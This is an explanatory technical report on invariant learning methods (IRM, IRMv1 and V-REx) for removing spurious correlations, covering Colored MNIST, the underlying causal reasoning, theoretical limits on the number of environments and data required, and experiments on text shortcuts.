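# Invariant learning (IRM, V-REx and DIR) against spurious correlations, and how its reported results depend on the backbone model

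## Spurious correlations, environments and ordinary training

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods for building models that stay accurate when the data change. Ordinary training makes a model learn any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns that help only because of how the data were collected. Invariant learning starts from data gathered in several batches under different conditions, and looks for patterns whose relation to the label is the same in every batch. This report covers three such methods: invariant risk minimisation (IRM), variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) and, for graph data, discovering invariant rationales (DIR). *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that invariant methods sometimes help and sometimes do not.

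*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of a spurious correlation, a thought experiment about classifying photographs of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

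### Empirical risk minimisation

The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures how bad a prediction is, ERM picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss:

$$f_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

This formula has no term for where an example came from. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes ERM as pooling the data from all sources and ignoring the source label on each point.

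The formula also doesn't distinguish a cow's shape from the grass under it. If the background shifts the odds of "cow" even slightly among photographs with similar-looking animals, a model that adjusts its output for the background has a lower average loss than one that ignores it, so minimising the loss favours that adjustment. This is not a defect when the test photographs come from the same distribution as the training ones, because the grass then carries real information, but it becomes a problem when the distributions differ.

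The common practice of shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets hides this failure. The original NIST handwritten digits were collected from different writers under different conditions, and the creators of the popular MNIST version shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that shuffling discards evidence of which patterns are stable across writers.

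### Environments and kinds of shift

An environment is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, with its own distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ over inputs and labels. For example, photographs from one country could form an environment, or book reviews could form one environment and tweets another. The risk of a model in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P_e}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$. Arjovsky and colleagues aim to minimise the worst such risk, $\max_{e} R^e(f)$, over all environments that could occur, including those nobody has sampled. In practice, researchers approximate this with out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on test data drawn from a different distribution than the training data, such as the share of beach photographs that a classifier trained on pasture photographs gets right.

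A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's. Green is strongly linked to "cow" in both countries, but the difference between them suggests that the link is spurious. An invariant predictor relies only on features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment (here, each country). Formally, it uses a representation $\Phi(X)$ of the input for which $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h]$ does not depend on the environment. In this example, the goal would be a classifier that uses only the animal's shape. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the same guess can also satisfy the condition, so a useful method must require low loss as well.

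Papers define invariant features differently. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a feature invariant when its distribution given the label is the same in training and test, whereas the IRM condition concerns the distribution of the label given the feature. A feature that meets the first condition also meets the second if class proportions are the same everywhere, but may not if they change.

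Since $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$, a distribution can change in two ways. In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. For example, a classifier trained mostly on photographs of adult cows is tested mostly on calves, but the correct label for each photograph stays the same. In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes, as when green backgrounds that used to appear with cows now appear with camels. Gui, Li and colleagues (2022) build both kinds of shift from the same datasets in *GOOD*, a benchmark for graph data. They acknowledge that the separation is imperfect, because changing how a background feature relates to the label also changes how often it appears alongside the other features.

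The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift determines what an invariance method can achieve. Under pure covariate shift, the whole input already has a fixed relation to the label, so an invariance method has no reason to discard any features. Krueger and colleagues (2020) make this point against IRM in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, the paper that introduced V-REx. Under concept shift, a method can detect the features it should discard only if their relation to the label differs between training environments. Zhou and colleagues prove, in a linear model, that if the environments do not differ in their spurious relations, the invariant part can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. Their analysis also suggests that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

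### Why causes should stay put

The study of causation gives the reason to expect a stable relation. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three quantities. $X_1$ is random, $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The task is to predict $Y$.

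A regression on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on both inputs puts weights of 1/11 on $X_1$ and 10/11 on $X_2$ in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. ERM on the pooled data therefore puts most of its weight on $X_2$, which works well within the training data because $X_2$ is a nearly exact copy of $Y$. But if someone fixes $X_2$ at one million, the ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000. The prediction from $X_1$ is as good as before, because fixing $X_2$ replaces the equation that produces $X_2$ but doesn't change the one that produces $Y$.

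Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this old observation into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It relies on the principle that the distribution of a target given all its direct causes does not change when something interferes with other variables, provided nothing interferes with the target itself. For every subset of the measured variables, the procedure tests whether a single regression of the target on those variables could hold in all environments, with the same error distribution in each. It rejects the subsets that fail and returns the variables common to all that pass. The true set of direct causes passes with a high probability that the user chooses, so with at least that probability, every variable returned is a direct cause.

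One of their examples uses data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the experiments with interventions than in those without, so the empty set of predictors was rejected. When they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the set containing only YPL273W was not rejected. If the environments are identical, the empty set is not rejected either, and the procedure returns no predictors, which is safer than returning wrong ones.

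For this guarantee, Peters and colleagues work mainly with linear models and mostly assume that no hidden variable influences the target. The number of subsets to test also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Images pose a worse problem, which Arjovsky and colleagues stress. The measured variables are pixels, and pixels don't cause the objects they show. Any causal structure lies among things in the scene, which a model would first have to extract from the pixels. IRM came from trying to learn that extraction and the invariance together.

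### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues also built the test case on which much of the later argument turns. Colored MNIST takes the grey images of handwritten digits from MNIST and processes each in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
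3. Choose a colour that matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0), except that with probability $p_e$ the other colour replaces it. In the two training environments $p_e$ is 0.1 and 0.2. In the test environment it is 0.9.

Shape influences the label and the label influences colour, just as $X_1$ influences $Y$ and $Y$ influences $X_2$ above. The accuracies of two simple rules can be computed without training. The colour rule predicts 1 for red and 0 for green, so it is right whenever the colour matches the label. The shape rule recognises every digit correctly and predicts its preliminary label, so it is right whenever step 2 did not flip that label.

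| Rule | Training, $p_e = 0.1$ | Training, $p_e = 0.2$ | Training data pooled | Test, $p_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

ERM uses only the pooled data, and the pooled column shows that colour is ten percentage points more accurate than shape. Even when a model can use both features, the most accurate classifier on the training data always predicts the class indicated by colour, and shape affects only its confidence. When shape and colour indicate the same class in the pooled data, that class is correct about 94% of the time. When they indicate different classes, colour is correct about 65% of the time, because $0.25 \times 0.85$ exceeds $0.75 \times 0.15$.

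Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, worked this out for a simplified version with one bit for shape and one for colour. With labels of +1 and −1 and a squared loss, ERM outputs about ±0.89 when the bits agree and ±0.31 when they differ, always with the sign of the colour bit. In the test environment that sign is wrong 90% of the time, and the loss is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the predictor that uses only shape and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero. Real networks behave similarly. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM had 17.1% accuracy in the test environment.

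Colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy in one training environment and 80% in the other, while shape is 75% accurate in both. Pooling the environments discards this information, which is visible in the separate training columns. An invariance method has to use the ten-point difference in colour's accuracy to reject colour, even though colour is the stronger predictor in both environments.

Nagarajan and colleagues show that ERM can fail even with clean labels, when an invariant feature such as shape predicts the label perfectly and a spurious one such as colour adds nothing. They turned MNIST digits into features from which a linear classifier could separate the two classes without error, then added a two-valued feature to represent the background. In training, this feature matched the label at a rate they varied from 50% to 100%; in the test, it never matched. The higher the training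 rate, the lower the test accuracy of the maximum-margin classifier, the linear separator that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest training points. They trace the failure to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical.

A network trained with ERM may still learn shape. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) analysed a two-layer convolutional network on data with the Colored MNIST probabilities. They proved that ERM learns the invariant and spurious features at the same time, and learns the spurious one faster throughout if it is more strongly correlated with the label. They argue that this explains why other researchers got good OOD accuracy by keeping the features of an ERM-trained network and retraining only the final classifier on unbiased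 data. The proof covers a very simple network, but it suggests that which features a model learns and how it uses them are worth examining separately.

### Backbones and objectives

Many models can be written as $f = w \circ \varphi$, where $\varphi$ turns the input into a list of numbers, called features, and $w$ is a classifier, often a single linear layer, that turns the features into a prediction. The backbone is the network that computes $\varphi$. The training objective is the quantity that training minimises, such as the average loss in ERM. ERM, IRM and V-REx are objectives, which are chosen separately from the backbone, so a researcher can apply any of them to a small network or a large one. The original Colored MNIST experiments used a network with three fully connected layers, for which *Fishr* (2021) gives a hidden width of 390 units.

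An experimenter has to keep the backbone fixed to measure what an objective contributes. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) freezes DistilBERT, a pretrained language model that maps a text to 768 numbers, and trains one linear layer on top, once with ERM and once with IRMv1, the trainable version of IRM, so both objectives adjust the same parameters. Across nine combinations of dataset and artificial shortcut, with the shortcut reversed in the test data, IRMv1 beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. This difference is the gain over ERM, meaning a method's OOD accuracy minus that of ERM with the same backbone, data and tuning. The results are strong evidence that the objective produced the gain on this encoder, but they don't show how large the gain would be on another.

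For graphs the usual backbone is a graph neural network (GNN). A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, as a molecule consists of atoms joined by bonds, and each node starts with a vector of features, such as the type of atom. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) divides the computation into a message-passing phase and a readout phase. In each round of message passing, every node $v$ collects the current vectors of its neighbours $N(v)$ and combines them with its own:

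$$h_v^{(t)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

After $t$ rounds, a node's vector reflects everything within $t$ steps of it. The readout, or pooling, then merges all node vectors into one vector for the whole graph, typically by taking a sum, a mean or a maximum, according to *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks* (2023). The result must not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. A final feed-forward network turns the graph's vector into a prediction. GNNs differ in how they aggregate, combine and pool. For example, summing over neighbours retains information about how many there were, which averaging loses. Two GNNs can therefore extract different features from the same graph under the same training objective.

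## Invariant risk minimisation: one classifier that is best everywhere

Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of measured variables, which doesn't work for pixels. IRM lets a network build its own features and requires that one classifier on top of them be the best possible in every environment. With $\Phi$ for the features, $w$ for the classifier and $R^e$ for the risk in environment $e$, Arjovsky and colleagues state the problem as

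$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The problem has two levels. The constraint on the right admits only pairs $(\Phi, w)$ for which no other classifier does better on the same features in any environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) treats these pairs as a set of invariant predictors. The minimisation on the left then picks the pair with the lowest total loss from this set.

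Suppose $\Phi$ keeps the colour of the grass in the cow photographs. The best classifier gives green more weight in the country where more of the cows stand on green pasture. No single $w$ is best in both countries, so the constraint excludes this $\Phi$. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint is equivalent to the earlier condition that $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ be the same in every environment, except that it compares two environments only at feature values $h$ that occur in both.

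### An example with three variables

The earlier example with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$ of the target $Y$ makes the method easy to follow by hand, given smaller numbers. Let $\sigma^2$, the variance of both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$, be 1 in a quiet environment and 4 in a noisy one. The noise in $X_2$ still has variance 1. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

| Inputs used | Quiet, $\sigma^2=1$ | Noisy, $\sigma^2=4$ |
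|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/5 and 4/5 |

In the regression on $X_2$ alone, the coefficient is $2\sigma^2/(2\sigma^2+1)$, which changes with $\sigma^2$. Only the regression on $X_1$ is the same in both environments, so $\Phi(X)=X_1$ satisfies the constraint, while $\Phi(X)=X_2$ and $\Phi(X)=(X_1,X_2)$ don't.

### From the constraint to IRMv1

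Checking the constraint directly means finding the best classifier for each environment every time $\Phi$ changes, which is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty $\lambda\cdot D(w,\Phi,e)$, where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from being the best classifier in environment $e$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much $D$ counts relative to the ordinary loss.

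The squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own least-squares classifier is a poor choice for $D$, because it can become arbitrarily large near the right solution. Let the features be $(X_1, cX_2)$ and let $w=(1,0)$, so that the prediction is $X_1$ whatever the value of $c$. At $c=0$ the features don't include $X_2$, and the distance is zero. For a small non-zero $c$, the best classifier in the quiet environment is $(1/2,\ 1/(2c))$, because it has to undo the shrinking of $X_2$. Its second weight, and so the distance, grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. A penalty based on this distance would push training away from the solution.

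The least-squares classifier is the solution of the normal equations $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w=\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$. Instead of solving them, Arjovsky and colleagues measure how badly a given $w$ violates them:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\big\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\big\|^2.$$

In the example, this equals $c^2\sigma^4$, which is $c^2$ in the quiet environment and $16c^2$ in the noisy one. Both are smooth curves with their minimum at $c=0$.

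Training could still reduce this penalty without making the predictor any more invariant. For example, multiplying the features by 0.01 and the classifier by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes $D_{\text{lin}}$ 10,000 times smaller. Fixing the classifier $w$ prevents this rescaling. In principle, it doesn't restrict which predictors can be learned, because $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

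The fixed classifier can be a single number. For linear $\Phi$ and convex, differentiable losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a vector of coefficients $v$ is an invariant predictor exactly when $v^\top\nabla R^e(v)=0$ in every environment. This quantity is the rate at which the loss changes when all the coefficients in $v$ grow by the same proportion. It is therefore enough to check whether rescaling the model's output would lower the loss. They let $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself, multiply it by a dummy classifier $w$ fixed at 1.0, and penalise the squared derivative with respect to $w$. This gives IRMv1:

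$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Training never changes $w$, which is used only to measure a slope. For squared error, the slope is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2]\,(1-w_e^*)$, where $w_e^*$ is the multiplier that would give the lowest loss in environment $e$. The penalty is zero when that multiplier is 1 in every environment, or when $\Phi$ is zero. In practice, the slope is estimated from a random batch, and squaring this noisy estimate makes the penalty too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the slopes from two separate batches of the same environment.

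### What the penalty is for each predictor

The table compares four predictors in the three-variable example, using squared error as the loss. The ERM row shows the linear model with the lowest loss when the two environments have equal amounts of data.

| Predictor | Loss, quiet / noisy | Slope, quiet / noisy | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 |
| $\tfrac56 X_2$, the best pooled fit on $X_2$ alone | 0.75 / 0.92 | +0.83 / −0.83 | 1.39 |
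| $\tfrac27 X_1+\tfrac57 X_2$, ERM | 0.59 / 0.84 | +0.61 / −0.61 | 0.75 |
| Always zero | 2 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 |

For the predictor $\tfrac56X_2$, the best multiplier is 0.8 in the quiet environment and about 1.07 in the noisy one. At a multiplier of 1, the slopes of the two environments' risks therefore have opposite signs. They cancel on the pooled data, so ERM gives no sign of a problem. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding them, so they can't cancel.

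The zero predictor also has no penalty, because rescaling zero changes nothing. The ordinary loss has to exclude it, and here it does, since the total loss is 10 for the zero predictor and 5 for $X_1$. These are the only two linear predictors with zero penalty in both environments, because the zero-penalty coefficients form an ellipse in each environment and the two ellipses meet only at these points. Arjovsky and colleagues draw a similar picture for the general linear case and note that the solutions form separate pieces, which makes the result of training sensitive to its starting point.

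The choice of $\lambda$ matters greatly even in this small problem. ERM has a total loss of 1.43, so $\lambda$ must exceed about 4.8 before $X_1$ has a lower IRMv1 objective than the ERM solution. Increasing $\lambda$ further shrinks the weight on $X_2$ but doesn't remove it. In the exact minimiser, this weight is 0.71 at $\lambda=0$, 0.20 at $\lambda=100$, 0.05 at $\lambda=10{,}000$ and 0.02 at $\lambda=100{,}000$. The decline is slow because a small change in the coefficient on $X_1$ can offset most of the penalty for a small weight on $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues' published sample code for a similar problem multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001, which is equivalent to a penalty weight of 100,000.

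The penalty can also be interpreted as the total variation of the loss as the classifier varies, where total variation measures how much a function changes over its range. Under this interpretation, one could penalise the absolute slope instead of its square, so that small slopes still incur a substantial penalty. In the example with $\lambda=100$, this would lower the weight left on $X_2$ from 0.20 to 0.03.

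### The original guarantee and experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments can carry over to all environments when $Y$ depends linearly on hidden invariant variables and the inputs are a linear mixture of these and spurious variables. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the result requires both $\Phi$ and $w$ to be linear. It also requires more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent directions that $\Phi$ keeps. With ten inputs, it requires more than 7 environments if $\Phi$ keeps five directions and more than 19 if it keeps one. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic and couldn't prove a similar result for nonlinear features.

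Their first experiment extends the three-variable example to ten-dimensional $X_1$ and $X_2$. Some versions add a hidden variable that influences all the others, and some scramble the inputs with a rotation. They trained on three environments and used one of them to choose $\lambda$. In most versions, IRMv1 estimated the true coefficients orders of magnitude more accurately than ERM. It also beat invariant causal prediction, which tended to reject most variables, including real causes.

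On Colored MNIST, they report these averages over ten runs:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule based on shape | 75% | 75% |

IRM's test accuracy is 49.8 percentage points higher than ERM's and only about six points lower than that of a network that never saw colour. IRM is still more accurate in training than in testing, which suggests that it relies slightly on colour. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the relation between the model's output and the label differed between environments, mostly at extreme outputs, where they had few examples.

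### How many environments IRM needs

Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study the case with many. In their data model, the label is +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities. The invariant features follow a normal distribution whose mean is the label times a fixed vector. The spurious features, which they call environmental, also follow a normal distribution, but its mean is the label times a vector that differs between environments. The classifier's input is some function of all these features. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective.

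When that function is linear and there are more environments than spurious dimensions, the IRM solution is exactly the best predictor that uses only invariant features. Otherwise, the IRM solution relies on spurious features, and some predictor that uses only spurious features even has a lower training loss than the best invariant one.

For example, suppose there are two spurious features, each with independent noise of variance 1. For the label +1, their means are 2 and 1 in one environment, and 1 and 2 in another. For the label −1, the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label differs between the two environments, but their sum has mean 3 (−3 for the label −1) and variance 2 in both. The same classifier on the sum is therefore best in both environments and satisfies the IRM constraint. A third environment with means 2 and 2 would rule out the sum. In general, each environment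 adds one equation that a combination of spurious features must satisfy, and there is usually a solution when there are at least as many features as equations.

Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious dimensions than environments. Zhou and colleagues find a similar requirement in their own linear model, where the general condition for finding the invariant features is at least one more environment than spurious dimensions. They add that fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in only a few directions. That may be why two environments were enough on Colored MNIST, though its data don't follow either model.

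For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly minimise the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training data, yet

give the same answers as ERM on nearly all inputs from environments whose means are far enough from those in training. If the spurious correlations are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. Kamath and colleagues explain that the construction works because its training environments barely overlap, so a flexible $\Phi$ can in effect memorise them. The proof does not show that gradient descent finds such a predictor. Even so, a small penalty in training is weak evidence of invariance far from the training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to several alternatives to IRM, including objectives that penalise differences in loss between environments.

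IRM can also fail to remove the background when labels have no noise. If an animal's shape determines the label exactly, $\Phi$ can keep both shape and background and still satisfy the constraint, because a classifier that uses only shape is best in every environment even when the background is available. Information-bottleneck variants of IRM penalise how much information $\Phi$ retains about the input, so training favours dropping the background. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM's original guarantees were mainly for regression, and that later work combining invariance with an information bottleneck proves results for classification under more specific assumptions.

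### Predictors that IRMv1 wrongly accepts

Fixing $w$ to a single number can also change the solution. Kamath and colleagues show this by changing the noise levels in their two-bit version of Colored MNIST. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment. The table gives each method's exact solution with unlimited data, using half the squared error as the loss. The outputs always have the sign of the shape bit.

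| Method | Output when bits agree | Output when bits differ | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | ±0.94 | ±0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any classifier allowed | ±0.80 | ±0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a scalar classifier | ±0.96 | ±0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor learned under the scalar version, which IRMv1 approximates, uses colour more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. It has zero slope in both training environments because two errors cancel. When the bits agree and both point to +1, the average label is 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other, so an output of 0.96 is too high. When the bits differ and shape points to +1, the average label is 0.38 in one and 0.50 in the other, so an output of 0.29 is too low. Scaling all outputs up would reduce the error in the second case and increase it in the first by the same amount. The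 full constraint applies to each output's match with the average label separately, which rules out this predictor because the averages differ between environments.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a linear classifier of any dimension accepts exactly the same predictors as a scalar one, so a longer vector for $w$ doesn't help. Neither do infinitely many training environments of this kind. In this example, all three predictors choose the same class for every input and are right 90% of the time, so only their confidence is wrong. With the noise levels of the original Colored MNIST, the scalar and full versions of IRM find the same predictor, so the original experiment couldn't have revealed the difference between them.

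One repair, known as MRI, reverses the condition by requiring the average feature value given the label, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X)\mid Y]$, to be the same in every environment. This works in the two-bit example because the mix of colours among images with the same label differs between environments. The average of any output that depends on colour therefore differs too, so only predictors based on shape alone meet the condition.

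The reversed condition fails in the three-variable example, though. There, $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise that is the same in both environments, so $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid Y]=Y$ in both, and the condition accepts the spurious variable that IRM rejects. Arjovsky and colleagues raise a related concern about methods that match the whole distribution of features given the label. They say these methods could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the mix of digits and the class proportions are the same in all its environments, but would fail if the mix of digits changed.

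Even an invariant predictor can have different losses in different environments. Kamath and colleagues give an example with more than one invariant predictor, where IRM picks the one with the lowest loss in the training environments, although another does better in the remaining environments.

### Limited data and learnability

All of these results assume that each environment's distribution is known exactly. With a finite sample, a feature that is invariant in the population can look unstable. If shape is 75% accurate in both environments and each contains 100 images, the two observed accuracies typically differ by about six points by chance. In Colored MNIST, the difference that shows that colour is spurious is only ten points. Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling for this reason.

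Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate how much data is needed in a linear model where environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If $k$ of $d$ dimensions are invariant, the number of examples required from each environment grows in proportion to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features differ between them. Halving $\gamma$ therefore quadruples the requirement, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. The formula assumes that the environments differ along every spurious direction.

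Even with enough data, finding the invariant features can take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can solve if a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume. They don't derive that assumption from established results, and it concerns the worst case. In simulations with four environments and 20 features, 4 of them invariant, the best fast method they tried needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

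They also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which the rate of mismatched colours differed by 40 points between training environments, four times the original difference. With 500 training images, OOD accuracy was 69% for ERM, 72% for IRM and 82% for a network given grey images. With 2,000 images, it was 90%, 91% and 93%. More data brought IRM closer to the grey-image network but shrank IRM's gain over ERM from three points to one. These figures aren't comparable with those of Arjovsky and colleagues, because the label noise in their dataset limits a rule based on shape to 75% accuracy.

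Greater diversity among the training environments doesn't necessarily increase the gain over ERM either. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-off group, such as waterbirds photographed on land, in three image datasets. For CelebA and Waterbirds, low diversity means that the training environments share a strong bias, and high diversity means that they share none.

| Dataset | Low diversity, ERM / IRM | High diversity, ERM / IRM |
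|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% / 61% | 76% / 84% |
| CelebA, hair colour with gender as the shortcut | 76% / 82% | 89% / 90% |
| Waterbirds, bird type with background as the shortcut | 68% / 74% | 84% / 86% |

IRM and ERM both improve as the training environments become more diverse, but ERM improves more on CelebA and Waterbirds, so IRM's lead there falls from six points to one or two. The low-diversity result on Colored MNIST is harder to explain. IRM was seven points ahead even though the two training environments had identical colour statistics, and under the linear theory no method could then identify colour as spurious. Perhaps the penalty helps by discouraging overconfident outputs, which doesn't require the environments to differ.

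### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent test of whether IRMv1 can remove a known shortcut. They trained the linear layer on top of the frozen DistilBERT for 25,000 steps with $\lambda=100$, on three tasks: judging whether book reviews are helpful, sorting news by topic and telling romance films from thrillers by their plot descriptions. Each task had two training environments and three versions of the shortcut:

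- **Label-generated:** They inserted a word tied to the label, such as "moon" or "sun" in the book reviews, before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. They also flipped 20% of the training labels.
- **Confounding:** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported that variable 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other and always in the test.
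- **Selection bias:** They inserted nothing, but chose examples so that an existing property of the text, such as its length, matched the label in 70% of one environment and 90% of the other. The test contained only mismatches.

Averaged over three runs, OOD accuracy changed as follows from ERM to IRMv1:

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
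| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

On data resembling the training set, IRMv1 lost 2.2 to 11.7 points, as expected when a model stops using a useful shortcut. The set-up has a single planted shortcut and a linear classifier, which is close to the favourable case in the theory. Label noise made little difference to IRMv1. For book reviews with a shortcut generated from the label, raising the noise from 0% to 25% reduced ERM's OOD accuracy from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRMv1 with $\lambda=100$ stayed at about 67%.

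Two details weaken these results. Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda=100$ by comparing OOD accuracies, which a user facing an unknown shift couldn't do. They also write that every IRM setting in that search consistently beat ERM, but in their table of results, ERM beats all four settings in each of the 12 confounding cases. For book reviews with 20% label noise, for example, ERM scores 75.2% and IRMv1 with $\lambda=100$ scores 72.3%. Those figures average over different shortcut strengths, so they may not match the main results, but they make the confounding gains less certain than the others.

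Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 on real biographies, using the existing correlation between gender and profession. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the relation in the test data. They also flipped 25% of the training labels and raised $\lambda$ to 1,000. Across ten pairs of professions, average OOD accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRMv1. The average gain was 43.9 points for pairs that DistilBERT represents similarly, such as physician and nurse, and 26.9 points for dissimilar pairs such as rapper and nurse, where ERM can use better alternatives to gender in the text. For attorney and paralegal, however, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%.

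The gain nearly disappeared when the shortcut had a meaning of its own. In 5% of a set of film reviews, the shortcut was an actor's name, with Morgan Freeman linked to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones. The name always matched the sentiment in one environment and matched it 85% of the time in the other. Grunenwald and colleagues tested each review in its original form, with the matching actor's name and with the misleading one. Overall accuracy was 73.9% for ERM, 74.5% for IRMv1 with $\lambda=10$ and 70.4% with $\lambda=100$. The stronger penalty reduced reliance on the name, since accuracy with the misleading actor rose from 57.4% under ERM to 67.1%. But on positive reviews, the model with $\lambda=100$ was about five points more accurate with the misleading actor than with the original text, so it had learned to use the name in the opposite direction.

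## V-REx: equal loss in every environment

IRM requires one classifier to be the best possible in every environment. V-REx uses a simpler condition, that the model have the same loss in every environment. Krueger and colleagues derive this condition in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* by extending an older method, worst-case training.

### From worst-case training to MM-REx

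Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the highest loss over all mixtures of the $m$ training environments. With $q_e$ for the share of environment $e$ in the mixture, this loss is

$$\max_{q_e\ge 0,\ \sum_e q_e=1}\ \sum_e q_e R^e(f)=\max_e R^e(f).$$

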